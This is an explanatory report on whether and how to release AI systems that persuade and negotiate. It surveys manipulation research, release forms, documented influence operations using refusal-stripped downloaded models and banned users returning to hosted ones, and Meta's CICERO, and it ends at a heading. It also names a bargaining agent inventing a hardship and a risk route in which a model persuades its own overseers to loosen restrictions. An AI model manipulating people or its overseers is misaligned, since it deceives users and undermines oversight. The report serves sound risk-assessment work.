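# Release decisions for AI systems that can negotiate and persuade

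## What these systems are and what releasing one means

Some AI systems can change people's minds in conversation, bargain over a price, or bring several parties to act together. Most are large language models, which are programs that learn from enormous amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing and are then trained further to hold conversations and carry out tasks. If a laboratory finds that it has an agent (a model that takes a series of steps towards a goal, such as exchanging messages until a deal closes) that does these things well, it must decide who gets access. It can keep the agent for its own staff, let customers use it over the internet while the model stays on the laboratory's machines, give a copy to researchers it has approved, or publish the model for anyone to download, which it cannot undo.

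### Persuasion, manipulation, negotiation and coalition-building

Persuasion is any attempt to change what a person believes or does by communicating with them, as when a doctor explains to a patient why she should finish her antibiotics. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) treats persuasion as one form of influence among several. A person can, at least in theory, resist persuasion, whereas coercion works through threats or through incentives nobody could refuse, and exploitation takes unfair advantage of someone's circumstances.

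Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses or weakens a person's reasoning. For example, a car dealer might invent a second buyer so that the customer signs before thinking it over. El-Sayed and colleagues contrast manipulation with rational persuasion, which gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulative output exploits cognitive biases (predictable errors of judgement, such as fearing a loss more than valuing an equal gain) or misrepresents the facts, in ways likely to make the person's decision worse. Deception, which plants a false belief, is one form of manipulation, but a manipulator can often use guilt or flattery instead.

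Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, uses "persuasion" more narrowly, to mean giving reasons that people can inspect and reject. The broader usage suits a release decision better, because the same model can persuade in this sense and also influence people in other ways, and anyone who gets the model gets both abilities. The two are also hard to separate in practice. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and also shames the client about their body. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a broad review of the evidence on AI risks, researchers still disagree about how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

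In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of harm from manipulation. Process harm comes from bypassing someone's judgement, and on their account all manipulation causes it. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt succeeds and the new belief or action is bad for the person. Honest persuasion can also end badly. In an example from El-Sayed and colleagues, someone follows sound advice to give a child a nutritious meal, not knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients. A laboratory can look for process harm before release by reading what its model writes, but outcomes depend on people the laboratory doesn't know.

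The Harvard Law School Program on Negotiation's *What is negotiation?* (2021) uses the definition from the handbook *Getting to Yes*, "back-and-forth communication designed to reach an agreement" between sides whose interests partly overlap and partly conflict. The sides can reach a deal without either changing its mind about anything. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an office experiment in which copies of the company's Claude model traded belongings on behalf of 69 employees. One agent asked for about $75 for a ten-year-old folding bike. The buyer's agent pointed out that the tyres and the latch needed work and offered $55. The seller's agent countered with $65, and the buyer's agent accepted. The exchange also involved some persuasion. The buyer had asked for an agent that talked like a cowboy down on his luck, and the agent pleaded that it had walked until its boots had holes.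 Inventing a hardship to get a lower price would usually count as manipulation, though here the listener was another copy of Claude.

Coalition-building means getting several parties to act together by proposing plans, trading favours, and keeping or breaking commitments. *Coalitions and networks* defines coalitions as partnerships among distinct actors that coordinate action to pursue shared goals. For example, three tenants might agree not to sign the landlord's new lease unless all of them do, and the landlord might then offer one of them a discount to sign alone. Promises matter more here than in the bike example, because each tenant acts on what the others say they will do later. Meta's CICERO, an agent for the board game Diplomacy, had to win allies among human players this way.

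### Weights, post-training and hosted access

A language model is stored as a set of large files of numbers, called its weights. Training starts with more or less random numbers and gradually adjusts them until the model predicts text well, so the final weights hold what the model has learned. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) calls them the parameters that define a model's behaviour. To produce an answer, a computer converts the user's text into numbers, runs them through many calculations with the weights, and converts the result into the next piece of text. Anyone with the weights, a suitable computer and some standard software can run the model without anything more from the developer.

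The hardware needed to run a released model can be expensive. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, which take up 810 gigabytes of memory at two bytes each. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) estimate that the processors to run it cost about $300,000, or $200,000 if each weight is stored in one byte, which loses some precision. They use such figures to argue that release is different from access, because a laboratory can make a model available to everyone while few can afford to run it. Renting a machine is cheaper than buying one, however. Other models are far smaller. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) notes that some fit on a personal device, and that most of the capable models with published weights, including GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, now come from China.

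A base model is trained to predict text. It contains a great deal of knowledge but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training is further training that changes how the base model behaves. The developer trains it on examples of good answers, rewards it for answers that people rate highly, and teaches it to refuse some requests. A developer who wants a more persuasive model can also reward it for conversations in which it changed the other person's mind. Post-training changes the same weights as the original training, so anyone who has the weights can continue it, usually on a much smaller scale (called fine-tuning), and train the model to stop refusing.

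Besides the model's weights, a system includes the standing instructions that set the model's role, filters on its inputs and outputs, and tools for searching or sending messages. Anthropic's bargaining agents were general-purpose Claude models with instructions that drew on a short interview with each employee. A laboratory may therefore release a capable negotiator without trying to build one.

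With hosted access, the weights stay on the developer's servers. Users send text through a website or an app, or from their own software through an API (application programming interface, a channel by which one program calls another), and receive text back.

### The range of release forms

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, arranged the choices along a line from closed to open, with six positions.

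| Form of release | What outsiders get | What the developer keeps | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement | Everything | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | Smaller versions first, or access for a few people first | The option of stopping before the next stage | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
| Hosted | Use through a website or app | The weights, the records of use, the power to cut users off | Midjourney |
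| API | Use from their own software, sometimes with fine-tuning | The same, with less say over what customers build | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights | Often the training data and training code | DeepSeek R1 |
| Fully open | Weights, data, code and documentation | No control over copies | EleutherAI's GPT-J |

Staged release doesn't quite fit this list, because it is a process that ends at one of the other positions. GPT-2, for example, was released in stages, and anyone can download it today. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves staged release out of a similar table and gives fine-tuning through an API its own row. That row is useful for persuasive systems because customers who can fine-tune a hosted model can change its behavior without access to its weights.

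A developer can gate either a hosted service or a download by restricting it to approved applicants, but gating works much better for a service. Approved users of a download can pass the files on, and the developer may never find out. Solaiman gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Its developer, Stability AI, began with hosted access and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) accordingly places the critical boundary at the point where weights become public.

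A laboratory also has to decide what to do with each part of a system, because it can release the paper, the code, the weights and the training data separately. Meta has published the weights of its Llama models and code for running them, but not the code that trained them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* therefore calls such models "open-weight" and reserves "open source" for more complete releases. EleutherAI released training data in the Pile, a collection of text that other developers have used to train their own models. People can use weights immediately. With a detailed paper and the training code, a competent team can build its own version, which takes longer but leaves the team free of any restraints the original model had. Solaiman counts the paper and training code among the parts with a high risk of misuse. If a laboratory had trained a persuasive system on thousands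 of conversations, labelled by whether the persuasion succeeded, releasing those records would help researchers study manipulative tactics but would also help others train a similar system.

### What publishing the weights gives up

A developer can publish a closed model's weights later, but cannot recall them once they are out. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls open-weight releases "one-directional" for this reason. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, then restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b as published weights, and Casper and colleagues count more than three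 million downloads of it a month. If that model had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have offered a corrected version, but every existing copy would have kept working as before. Hosting sites can take a model down, which deters casual users but doesn't affect the copies people already have.

Flattery is a means of influence, so a laboratory with a persuasive agent should expect surprises similar to the GPT-4o case. That is a reason to delay, because a laboratory that waits can still publish the model next year but can't undo publication. During the delay, however, people who would have used the model have to go without it.

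The developer also can't see what people do with a model once they have downloaded it. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a host can monitor usage, limit its rate, detect anomalies, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. The developer can do none of this with a downloaded copy. A host might notice if one account asked for the same political argument in the voices of five hundred different citizens, but the developer can't see requests run on a private machine. Tse and colleagues add that a host can mark its output as machine-made, while someone running the weights can remove such marks, which makes it harder for platforms and fact-checkers to recognise a manipulation campaign.

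The difference between hosting a model and releasing its weights is easy to overstate. A host sees the text its model produces but seldom sees where that text goes, and Tse and colleagues point out that fine-tuning services can override the safeguards of hosted models too.

Users often gain the control that a developer gives up by publishing a model's weights. Solaiman and colleagues observe that a local copy keeps sensitive data in the user's hands and that no company can alter or withdraw it. A clinic that wanted a model to help patients stop drinking might insist on both. Published weights also let outsiders check whether a model behaves as its developer claims, which matters when a system that argues with the public could have a hidden slant. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) acknowledges that release is irreversible but calls safe open-weight models public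 goods. The company, which publishes such models itself, proposes choosing the most open option that the evidence supports and reaching it in stages.

### Why persuasion is an awkward case

Developers can identify some dangerous abilities by the content they produce. Working instructions for a nerve agent, for example, are hazardous whoever asks for them. But the wording of a persuasive message seldom shows whether it is harmful. "Move your savings today" could be good advice from a bank that has spotted a thief in the account, or an attempt at fraud by the thief.

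People often want to be persuaded. El-Sayed and colleagues mention educational coaching, weight management and skill development, where customers accept persuasion for their own good. Simon suggests that public bodies could use persuasive systems to help people quit smoking or to draw them away from harmful conspiracy theories, and that the same systems could influence votes, recruit for a cult or swindle people out of money. Political campaigning falls between these uses. A party whose agent argues openly for its candidate is doing what canvassers have always done. If the agent poses as a hundred unconnected neighbours, the party is running an influence operation, which is an organised and usually covert effort to sway public opinion, even though each message might read the same as one from an agent that argues openly.

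Whether persuasion does harm depends as much on who receives it as on who sends it. Encouragement to eat less may help one person but endanger someone with an eating disorder. Harm can also build up over a conversation in which no single message looks wrong, because a model can adjust its approach to each reply and move someone by steps too small to notice, as El-Sayed and colleagues explain. This makes it hard to restrict only harmful persuasion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that measures against manipulation will probably also limit educational, emotional and commercial uses.

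If the harm depends on who is talking to whom, a developer needs to know something about both parties, and it can learn this only by hosting the system. This is probably the best reason to treat a strong persuader more cautiously than its text alone would suggest. But a host that uses this knowledge becomes the judge of which persuasion is legitimate, in politics and religion as well as in advertising. Solaiman's more general worry is that judgements about acceptable output vary with culture and belief, while restricted access leaves them to a few large companies, most of them in Western countries. Bargaining adds a difficulty even when no one is dishonest. In a dispute over rent, every pound the landlord's agent wins comes from the tenant, so a tenant who cannot get an equally good agent is worse off than if neither side had one.

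## How released chat models have been misused

What people have done with earlier chat models is the best guide to how they might misuse a persuasive agent. Four releases from 2022 and early 2023 come up often in arguments about openness, but they provide less evidence about deliberate misuse than their fame suggests.

Two chat models released in 2022 mainly embarrassed their developer, Meta. In August the company put BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that could search the web, on a public website. It also published the weights of the smaller versions and offered the largest to researchers on request. Within days users got the chatbot to repeat antisemitic conspiracy theories and say that Donald Trump had won the 2020 election, but Meta kept the site open. In November Meta released Galactica, a model trained on scientific papers, with a public demonstration and downloadable weights. Galactica wrote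 fluent articles with invented references, and Meta closed the demonstration after three days, though anyone could still download the weights. In both cases the problem was false or offensive output shown to users who were often trying to provoke mistakes, and nobody was using the model to deceive someone else.

In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about machine learning, created GPT-4chan by fine-tuning EleutherAI's GPT-J on more than three years of posts from the politics board of 4chan, a forum notorious for racist abuse. He let bots running the model post there without telling the board's users, and they made about 15,000 posts in a day. Kilcher also put the weights on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Hugging Face soon blocked the download, but people already had copies.

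In February 2023, Meta offered researchers gated access to LLaMA. About a week later someone posted the model files on 4chan, and Meta could do little except ask websites to remove them. Within weeks, a Stanford team had spent less than $600 to train the smallest LLaMA model to follow instructions. Investigators have traced a large influence operation to a later model in the same family, which Meta published deliberately, but they have not publicly traced one to the leaked files.

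### Operations that ran on downloaded models

CopyCop, which other researchers call Storm-1516, is a network of fake news websites that spreads stories against Ukraine and its Western supporters. Recorded Future (2024), a threat intelligence company, linked the network to Russia, partly because some of its infrastructure was there. At that time the sites published over 19,000 articles a month, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia spreads AI-generated disinformation by imitating Western news outlets*. John Mark Dougan, a US citizen living in Moscow, has said he owned some of the related sites but denied that they were part of a Russian operation.

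The fullest account is Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025). The company counted at least 300 new sites between January and September 2025. It judged that Dougan very likely ran them with support from the Center for Geopolitical Expertise in Moscow and the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. The GRU reportedly helped pay for the machines that run his language models. The analysts inferred the likely model from several clues. One article on a fake American site included model output giving a knowledge cutoff of January 2023, close to that of one of Meta's Llama 3 models. Dougan had mentioned an "uncensored" Llama at a public event in Moscow, and a French television interview showed a script of his that called a program for running models locally. The analysts concluded that he might be using either of two popular versions of Llama 3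 that other developers had altered so that they seldom refuse requests. Each has 8 billion weights and can run on a good gaming computer.

The language model has a modest role, rewriting articles from real outlets so that the sites look like working newspapers. The damaging material, such as forged documents and videos of invented whistleblowers, probably comes from staff at the Center and sometimes from Dougan himself, and sympathetic influencers then spread it. Of 35 fake American sites that Recorded Future identified in April 2025, only six had carried such material or been mentioned on social media, while the other 29 just republished rewritten news.

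Investigators often grade influence operations on the Brookings Institution's Breakout Scale, which runs from 1, for posts that stay within one community on one platform, to 6, for an operation that provokes a change of policy or a call to violence. Recorded Future says that CopyCop's stories routinely reach 3 or 4 and have reached 5. But a year earlier, in *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* (2024), the company had found little or no amplification of the network's new AI-generated articles. The fakes that spread widely seem to be the ones that people made and influencers promoted.

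The model CopyCop ran itself repeatedly left stray remarks in published articles, such as a closing assurance that "the tone is objective and factual". Recorded Future attributes these to the removal of the model's refusals, which it notes can damage a model's ability to follow instructions. Newer open-weight models follow instructions much better than an 8-billion-weight model from 2024, so this problem has probably shrunk.

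The network remained active in 2026. Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub published a study of the network's efforts in Hungary's parliamentary election. Just before the US midterms, YAC News' *Russian Storm-1516 influence operation boosts Trump and GOP, targets Democratic Senate candidates* (2026) described faked claims against three candidates. Researchers interviewed in *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (Bond, 2026) saw Kremlin-backed groups returning to tactics from earlier elections.

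*Digital Yard Signs* (Linvill and Warren, 2024) documented at least 686 accounts on X that posed as conservatives, replied to real people's posts about American elections, and chatted about sport to look ordinary. According to Axios' *AI is already making it easier to spread election lies* (2024), the researchers suspected a domestic political group rather than a foreign government. It also reports that the operators began with ChatGPT but switched in June 2024 to Dolphin, which has fewer restrictions. One of the two models that CopyCop may use is also a version of Dolphin. Few people engaged with the X accounts' replies, and Linvill doubted that AI-written posts alone would sway many voters.

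A Chinese case became public in 2026 because one of the people involved also used a hosted model. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked in October 2025 for help planning a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who is now Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user returned with a status report on what was clearly the same campaign and asked for help polishing it. Other reports from this user described 300 operators in one province and trials of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese models with published weights. OpenAI could not confirm the trials. The campaign went ahead despite the refusal, but it is unclear whether the operators used a downloaded model to plan it or wrote the plan themselves.

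The campaigns achieved little. The anti-Takaichi videos that OpenAI found on YouTube had fewer than ten views each. By the user's own count, fewer than 150 of the unit's more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms drew more than 300 shares or comments. The user also claimed that harassment had driven some Chinese dissidents to post less or give up, and OpenAI took that claim more seriously.

### What the hosts have caught

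Companies that host models have supplied most of the public evidence of misuse. OpenAI's first report on influence operations, in May 2024, described five, none of which scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale (Dark Reading, *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*, 2024). Many later operations scored no higher. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two groups of accounts, probably Chinese, that complained about data centres and American tariffs and scored 1. OpenAI could not say why the operators had used an American service when they could have run a Chinese model themselves. They may have done so for convenience, in which case publishing weights would change less for such groups than one might expect.

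OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes a more elaborate scheme. Operators in Russia used ChatGPT to write posts promoting the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank in Israel. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet, some credited to the wrong author. The site also listed experts who had never agreed to appear there, including some from the Council on Foreign Relations, which published *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*. OpenAI put the campaign at the low end of Category 3 on the Breakout Scale, which rates the impact of influence operations from 1 to 6.

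The first serious successes came two months later. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes a Russian campaign in Latin America and an Iranian one that placed articles under the names of invented journalists. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* that OpenAI rated the Russian campaign 5 and the Iranian one 4, and that these were the first it had considered high-impact. The Iranian operators got almost 100 articles into about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets, though readers often ignored them. The Russian group spread a fake recording in which a water company employee said that the Bolivian government was about to cut off supplies to La Paz, and the government had to deny it. The group also ran a research centre whose local staff apparently did not know whom they worked for. Antoniuk (2026) points out in *OpenAI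 says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that those employees, not ChatGPT, produced much of what the centre published.

The most successful campaign that used a hosted model has the same score as CopyCop at its best, and both relied heavily on people. The record contains no evidence that operators reach a wider audience by running their own model. A Russian network called Rybar offers a rough test of how much the writing matters. Its operators had ChatGPT write comments in batches and posted them from different accounts. Some comments got tens of thousands of views, while others from the same batch got almost none. OpenAI concluded that the popularity of the account mattered more than the use of AI.

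Because OpenAI hosted the model, it could respond after the misuse had occurred by reading the operators' staff reports, closing their accounts and warning others. Banned operators can return, however. OpenAI (2025) describes a Russian operation, Stop News, that was using ChatGPT again after an earlier ban. It was making far fewer images by then. The French agency VIGINUM had noticed the same drop after Meta and OpenAI published their findings, so exposure can evidently change how an operation works even if it doesn't end it.

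### Five routes to harm

These cases, together with harms that people have argued for but not yet observed, suggest five routes for a laboratory to consider.

| Route | Who would do it | What limits them today | What holding the weights adds | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert political influence | Governments, their contractors, domestic campaigns | Reach and trust | No refusals or bans, and a free choice of slant | Documented on downloaded and hosted models |
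| Fraud | Criminal groups | Cost of finding victims and staffing the chats | Automated conversations that no host can cut off | Documented on hosted models |
| Exploitative bargaining | Landlords, lenders, employers, traders | Skill, and the other side's freedom to walk away | Training on private records of past deals | Argued for |
| Organising groups through fake personas | Governments, lobbyists, political groups | Trust, and the labour of keeping personas consistent | Hundreds of personas with no host to connect them | Fake crowds documented, AI-led organising argued for |
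| An AI system swaying its overseers | The system itself | Checks by other people and programs | Use under overseers the developer never chose | Argued for |

Lack of skill and the cost of producing text are already minor obstacles to political influence operations. NATO StratCom COE's *Beyond Spam Bots* warns that methods for removing a model's refusals are public and take little expertise. Getting attention is harder, and Simon considers it a bigger obstacle than persuading people who are already listening. Operators may have found a way around it by writing for chatbots instead of people. Dougan has spoken openly of wanting to feed Russian narratives into language models. For Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), researchers asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about subjects that mainstream news had hardly covered. On contested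 subjects, both repeated disputed or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of answers. The researchers chose questions where this was likely, so the rate for ordinary questions must be much lower. Still, text that nobody reads directly can reach people through an assistant they trust, and a small downloaded model can write it well enough.

AI comes closest to doing the persuading itself in fraud. OpenAI's February 2026 report describes a group, very likely in Cambodia, that advertised a fake dating agency to Indonesian men. A chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist greeted those who clicked and sent them to the messaging app Telegram, where staff and automated replies kept the conversation going. A "mentor" then pressed each man to pay for a series of tasks, using messages that ChatGPT had written or translated. The scammers' own notes suggest that they targeted hundreds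 of people at a time and took in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify these figures. They still had to buy advertisements, pay staff and collect the money. A downloaded model would mainly reduce the need for staff by handling more of the conversation, and no company could switch it off during a scam. OpenAI has also caught users in China trying to write phishing emails (messages that trick people into giving up passwords) with open-weight models.

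Negotiators can exploit people without lying to them. Suppose a lender has ten years of chats with customers who were behind on their payments. It could download a model and train it on those chats, where no hosting company would see, to recognise who will accept a bad repayment plan if pressed late at night. Today the lender is limited by consumer law, by some customers' ability to go elsewhere, and by the cost of skilled negotiators, who are too expensive to put on every small account. This example is hypothetical, and the harm might be hard to document even if it were common, since each customer would see only one slightly worse deal.

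Fake crowds, by contrast, are well documented. In February 2026 a Russian-linked bot network called Matryoshka used many fake accounts to turn the Jeffrey Epstein scandal against Western politicians, according to HSToday's *Report Highlights AI-Driven Russian Bot Network Using Scandals for Influence Operations*. CopyCop has set up a fake independence movement for the Canadian province of Alberta and a fake French royalist party. Getting real people to act together is harder, because they have to trust the organiser for months. The Latin American research centre did this with a false identity and paid jobs, but people ran the operation. Someone with a model good at coalition-building could try the same with many invented organisers at once, each remembering its own promises, though no known operation has yet built a lasting group of real people this way. The Conversation's *Swarms of AI bots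 can sway people's beliefs* raises a related worry about coordinated bots.

The last route needs no outside wrongdoer, because a persuasive model might talk the people who test or supervise it into loosening a restriction. These people talk to the model, read its explanations and decide whether to trust it. The nearest precedent is from 2022, when Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who had been testing the company's LaMDA chatbot, became convinced that it was sentient and took its case to the press. There is no sign that LaMDA was pursuing a plan, and Lemoine's colleagues were not persuaded. Google had not released the model, and keeping a system in-house still leaves the laboratory's own staff exposed to this risk. Publishing the weights extends the risk to every organisation that runs a copy, including many with nobody assigned to check the overseers' judgement.

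### What the record misses

Investigators find operations on hosted models by reading the operators' prompts. When they can't see those prompts, they depend heavily on the operators' carelessness. In 2023, a reply to a post from the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny's account included a refusal citing OpenAI's rules. *Hey, fellow humans!* (Thomas, 2023) traced the reply to a campaign aimed at Americans who supported Ukraine. DW's *AI-driven bot network trying to help Trump win US election* (2024) describes a pro-Trump account that announced it was an AI assistant developed by OpenAI. An article in The Conversation describes how researchers found over a thousand bots promoting cryptocurrency scams because the programmers had let refusals through.

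All three of those clues came from ChatGPT. People who use downloaded models have removed the most common sign of AI text, a posted refusal, by altering the models so that they never refuse. Other errors exposed CopyCop, and Dougan discussed his methods in public. A more discreet operator with a better model might have avoided both. The few documented cases on downloaded weights are therefore a minimum, and weak evidence that such operations are rare. Commercial interests may also bias the record, since OpenAI sells hosted access and Recorded Future sells monitoring.

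The evidence of low impact is somewhat firmer. A false story that reaches millions will usually attract fact-checkers whatever model its makers used, as the Bolivian recording did. If AI-written propaganda had set off several panics of that size a month, people would probably know. But the Breakout Scale measures how far a story spreads, not whether anyone believed it, and none of these investigations measured changes of opinion. They leave open whether persuasion works outside experiments, which matters when weighing risks and benefits.

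Private conversations are the largest gap in the evidence. The known political operations mostly published posts and articles that anyone can find. An agent that talked to people one at a time would leave almost nothing for outsiders to count, even if it changed many minds. OpenAI could describe the dating scam's conversations because the scammers had pasted them into ChatGPT.

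## What happened with negotiating game agents

Several teams have trained AI systems to negotiate in games, so researchers have complete records of some private conversations between people and an agent built to win them over. The main case is CICERO, which plays the board game Diplomacy, making alliances with people in ordinary English. Meta announced it in November 2022 and published its code and weights. For comparison, Facebook (now Meta) published the code of some simple bargaining bots in 2017, while the developers of Pluribus, a poker agent that bluffs, withheld its code in 2019.

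### How Diplomacy and CICERO work

In Diplomacy, seven players each run a European power in 1901 and compete for 34 supply centres, the map regions that count towards victory. A player who controls 18 wins outright. Most games end before then, and the players share the score according to how many centres they hold. Armies of equal strength block each other, so a player usually needs a neighbour's army to support an attack. Before each turn, the players talk privately in pairs. They then all submit orders at the same time, and nothing they promised is binding.

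A program can master chess by playing millions of games against itself. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues explain in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that this method fails in a game of alliances, because an agent trained only against copies of itself picks up habits that don't suit human partners. So they started from 125,261 games that people had played on webDiplomacy.net. About 40,000 of these included conversation, with nearly 13 million messages in all. Their agent, CICERO, combines a language model trained on those messages with a separate planning program. The language model has 2.7 billion weights, which is small enough to run on an ordinary gaming computer.

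CICERO begins each round of talks by using a model trained on the human games to predict each player's orders from the board and the conversation so far. An agent that relied on these predictions alone would be easy to exploit. In an example from Meta AI's *CICERO* (2022), a rival writes that he is glad CICERO has agreed to move its unit out of Paris. CICERO never agreed to this, but in the human games such a message usually followed a real agreement, so such an agent might move out.

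The planning program corrects for this. It assumes that every player wants a good score but also tends to behave as people usually do, and it looks for the policy π (a set of probabilities over possible moves) that makes this quantity as large as possible:

U(π) = u(π) − λ · D(π, τ)

Here u(π) is the player's expected score, given what the others will probably do. D(π, τ) measures how far π departs from τ, the human-like prediction from the previous step, and λ sets how heavily that departure is penalized. The larger λ is, the more the program predicts that the player will do what people in the records did after similar conversations, rather than whatever scores best. The program repeatedly recalculates each player's policy in turn, then chooses a move for CICERO.

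The plan then becomes an "intent", which pairs CICERO's own orders for this turn with the orders it is seeking from the other player. CICERO selects whichever of the other player's plausible moves would help it most. The language model writes several messages to fit the intent. For example, if CICERO plans to enter Bulgaria with Italy's help, a message might ask Italy for support there.

Finally, filters discard bad messages. Sixteen classifiers check for nonsense, and they caught 83% of it in a small test. Another filter removes messages that contradict the intent. A third estimates how each message would change the other players' moves and drops any that would leave CICERO worse off, such as one that tells a neighbour about a planned attack.

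The intents made the messages much more coherent. Two expert players on the team rated messages written for 126 game situations and judged 93% of CICERO's messages consistent with its plan, compared with 76% of those from a version that saw only the conversation.

Between August and October 2022, CICERO played 40 games in an online league against 82 people, with five minutes for each round of talks. It averaged 25.8% of the score, while its opponents averaged 12.4%. It ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five. The website stated in general terms that it took part in AI research, but the players didn't know that CICERO was in their games. The researchers withheld this partly because people in an earlier experiment had tried to identify the AI player so that they could attack it. Only one person voiced a suspicion, in a chat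 after a game. The researchers told everyone at the end and asked for consent to publish the conversations.

### What Meta released and on what terms

Meta set different conditions for different parts of the project.

| Part | Who could get it | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Anyone | Mostly the MIT licence, which allows commercial use |
| Weights | Anyone who obtained a password from Meta | A non-commercial licence (CC BY-NC 4.0) |
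| Conversations from over 40,000 human games | Universities and non-governmental organisations | A successful research proposal |
| Records of CICERO's own games | Anyone | Only conversations whose players had consented |
| Automated play on webDiplomacy | People whom the site's team approved | A key from the site, not from Meta |

The password no longer restricts access to the model. It is in the public instructions for ALLAN-DIP's *Diplomacy Cicero and Diplodocus*, another group's adaptation of the code, although Meta AI's page about the game still had instructions to request access in July 2026. The non-commercial licence still applies, but it would do little to deter a fraudster.

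webDiplomacy could refuse automated play on its site, even though it had no control over CICERO's weights. In a forum thread from soon after the release, *Requesting Key for Cicero?*, someone who had already asked Meta for the model wanted to run it on the site. A volunteer advised him to email the moderators and suspected that he would need more of a plan than "merely playing around with it". The site could not have stopped someone from copying CICERO's messages and moves across by hand, and anyone could run the game on a private server.

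Meta guarded the human conversations most closely. Meta AI's *Request for proposals* (2022) limited applications to academic institutions and non-governmental organisations and excluded government officials, political figures and politically affiliated businesses. Applications closed in February 2023. Bakhtin and colleagues say they did not publish the messages because players might have revealed personal details. The website had already removed names and other identifying information. Withholding the conversations made it harder to train a new language model in the same way. However, according to ALLAN-DIP's instructions, anyone with the weights and enough computing power can repeat the later training, in which the agent plays against itself, without any human games.

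Meta said in a short newsroom announcement, *CICERO* (2022), that it was opening the code and models so that researchers could build on them responsibly. In a longer announcement, Meta AI called Diplomacy a "safe sandbox" for studying interaction between people and AI. In the paper's supplement, Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledged that a conversational agent may learn to nudge people towards its objective, and said that any manipulation in this case concerned only plans in a board game. They could imagine others using the technique to teach someone a skill or to defraud them. They called for more research on protections, such as detecting machine-written text and requiring bots to identify themselves, before anyone deployed such technology in the real world.

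That argument supports publishing the weights better than it supports publishing the method. The weights are only useful for talking about Diplomacy. The method uses a planner to decide what the other person should do and a language model to write a message that gets them to do it, which could also work in a sales call. Meta published both at once. The team said in a Reddit question-and-answer session, under the name MetaAI_Official, that Meta had no plans to offer CICERO as a hosted service, so Meta would have no records of how people used the agent.

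### Strategy mattered more than talk

Meta AI's announcement said that people often preferred working with CICERO to working with other human players. Press coverage went further and described it as skilled at trickery. But the league results measured only how often CICERO won, and an agent can win at Diplomacy by negotiating skillfully or choosing good moves.

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) measured how well CICERO persuaded people separately from how often it won at Diplomacy. The researchers ran 24 games, each with two to four people and copies of CICERO in the remaining seats. Before each round of talks, the people entered the moves they were planning. If another player then suggested a different move and the person made it, the researchers counted this as persuasion. CICERO won 20 of the 24 games. People and CICERO each tried to persuade in roughly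 8% of their messages, but people followed only 10.9% of CICERO's suggestions, compared with 21.1% of those from other people.

Wongkamjan and colleagues also had copies of CICERO play each other, with some able to talk and others silent. The most useful form of communication added about 0.2 supply centres to a player's total, too little to distinguish from no effect. Playing as France, the easiest power, instead of Russia, a middling one, added 2.8. The result about communication is weaker evidence about people, because CICERO's copies were even less likely than people to take its suggestions.

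The players in the 2024 study knew that some of their opponents were AI, and could usually tell which by the end of a game. Some may have ignored good suggestions for that reason, so the 10.9% could understate CICERO's influence on people who think they are talking to another person, as the league players did. The software that identified persuasion also missed more than a quarter of the cases. Still, the gap is large, and it fits how CICERO works. The planner accounts for how a message will affect this turn's moves, but not for how the conversation will affect the relationship later in the game. Jonathan May, one of the researchers, told the USC Information Sciences Institute that CICERO is good because it picks the right moves, and that it struggles to be convincing.

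People may well have liked CICERO as an ally because it played well, without finding it persuasive. The difference matters to a laboratory deciding whether to release such a system, because anyone who downloaded CICERO for its skill at persuasion would have got a program that was excellent at Diplomacy strategy but mediocre at talking.

### Did CICERO deceive people?

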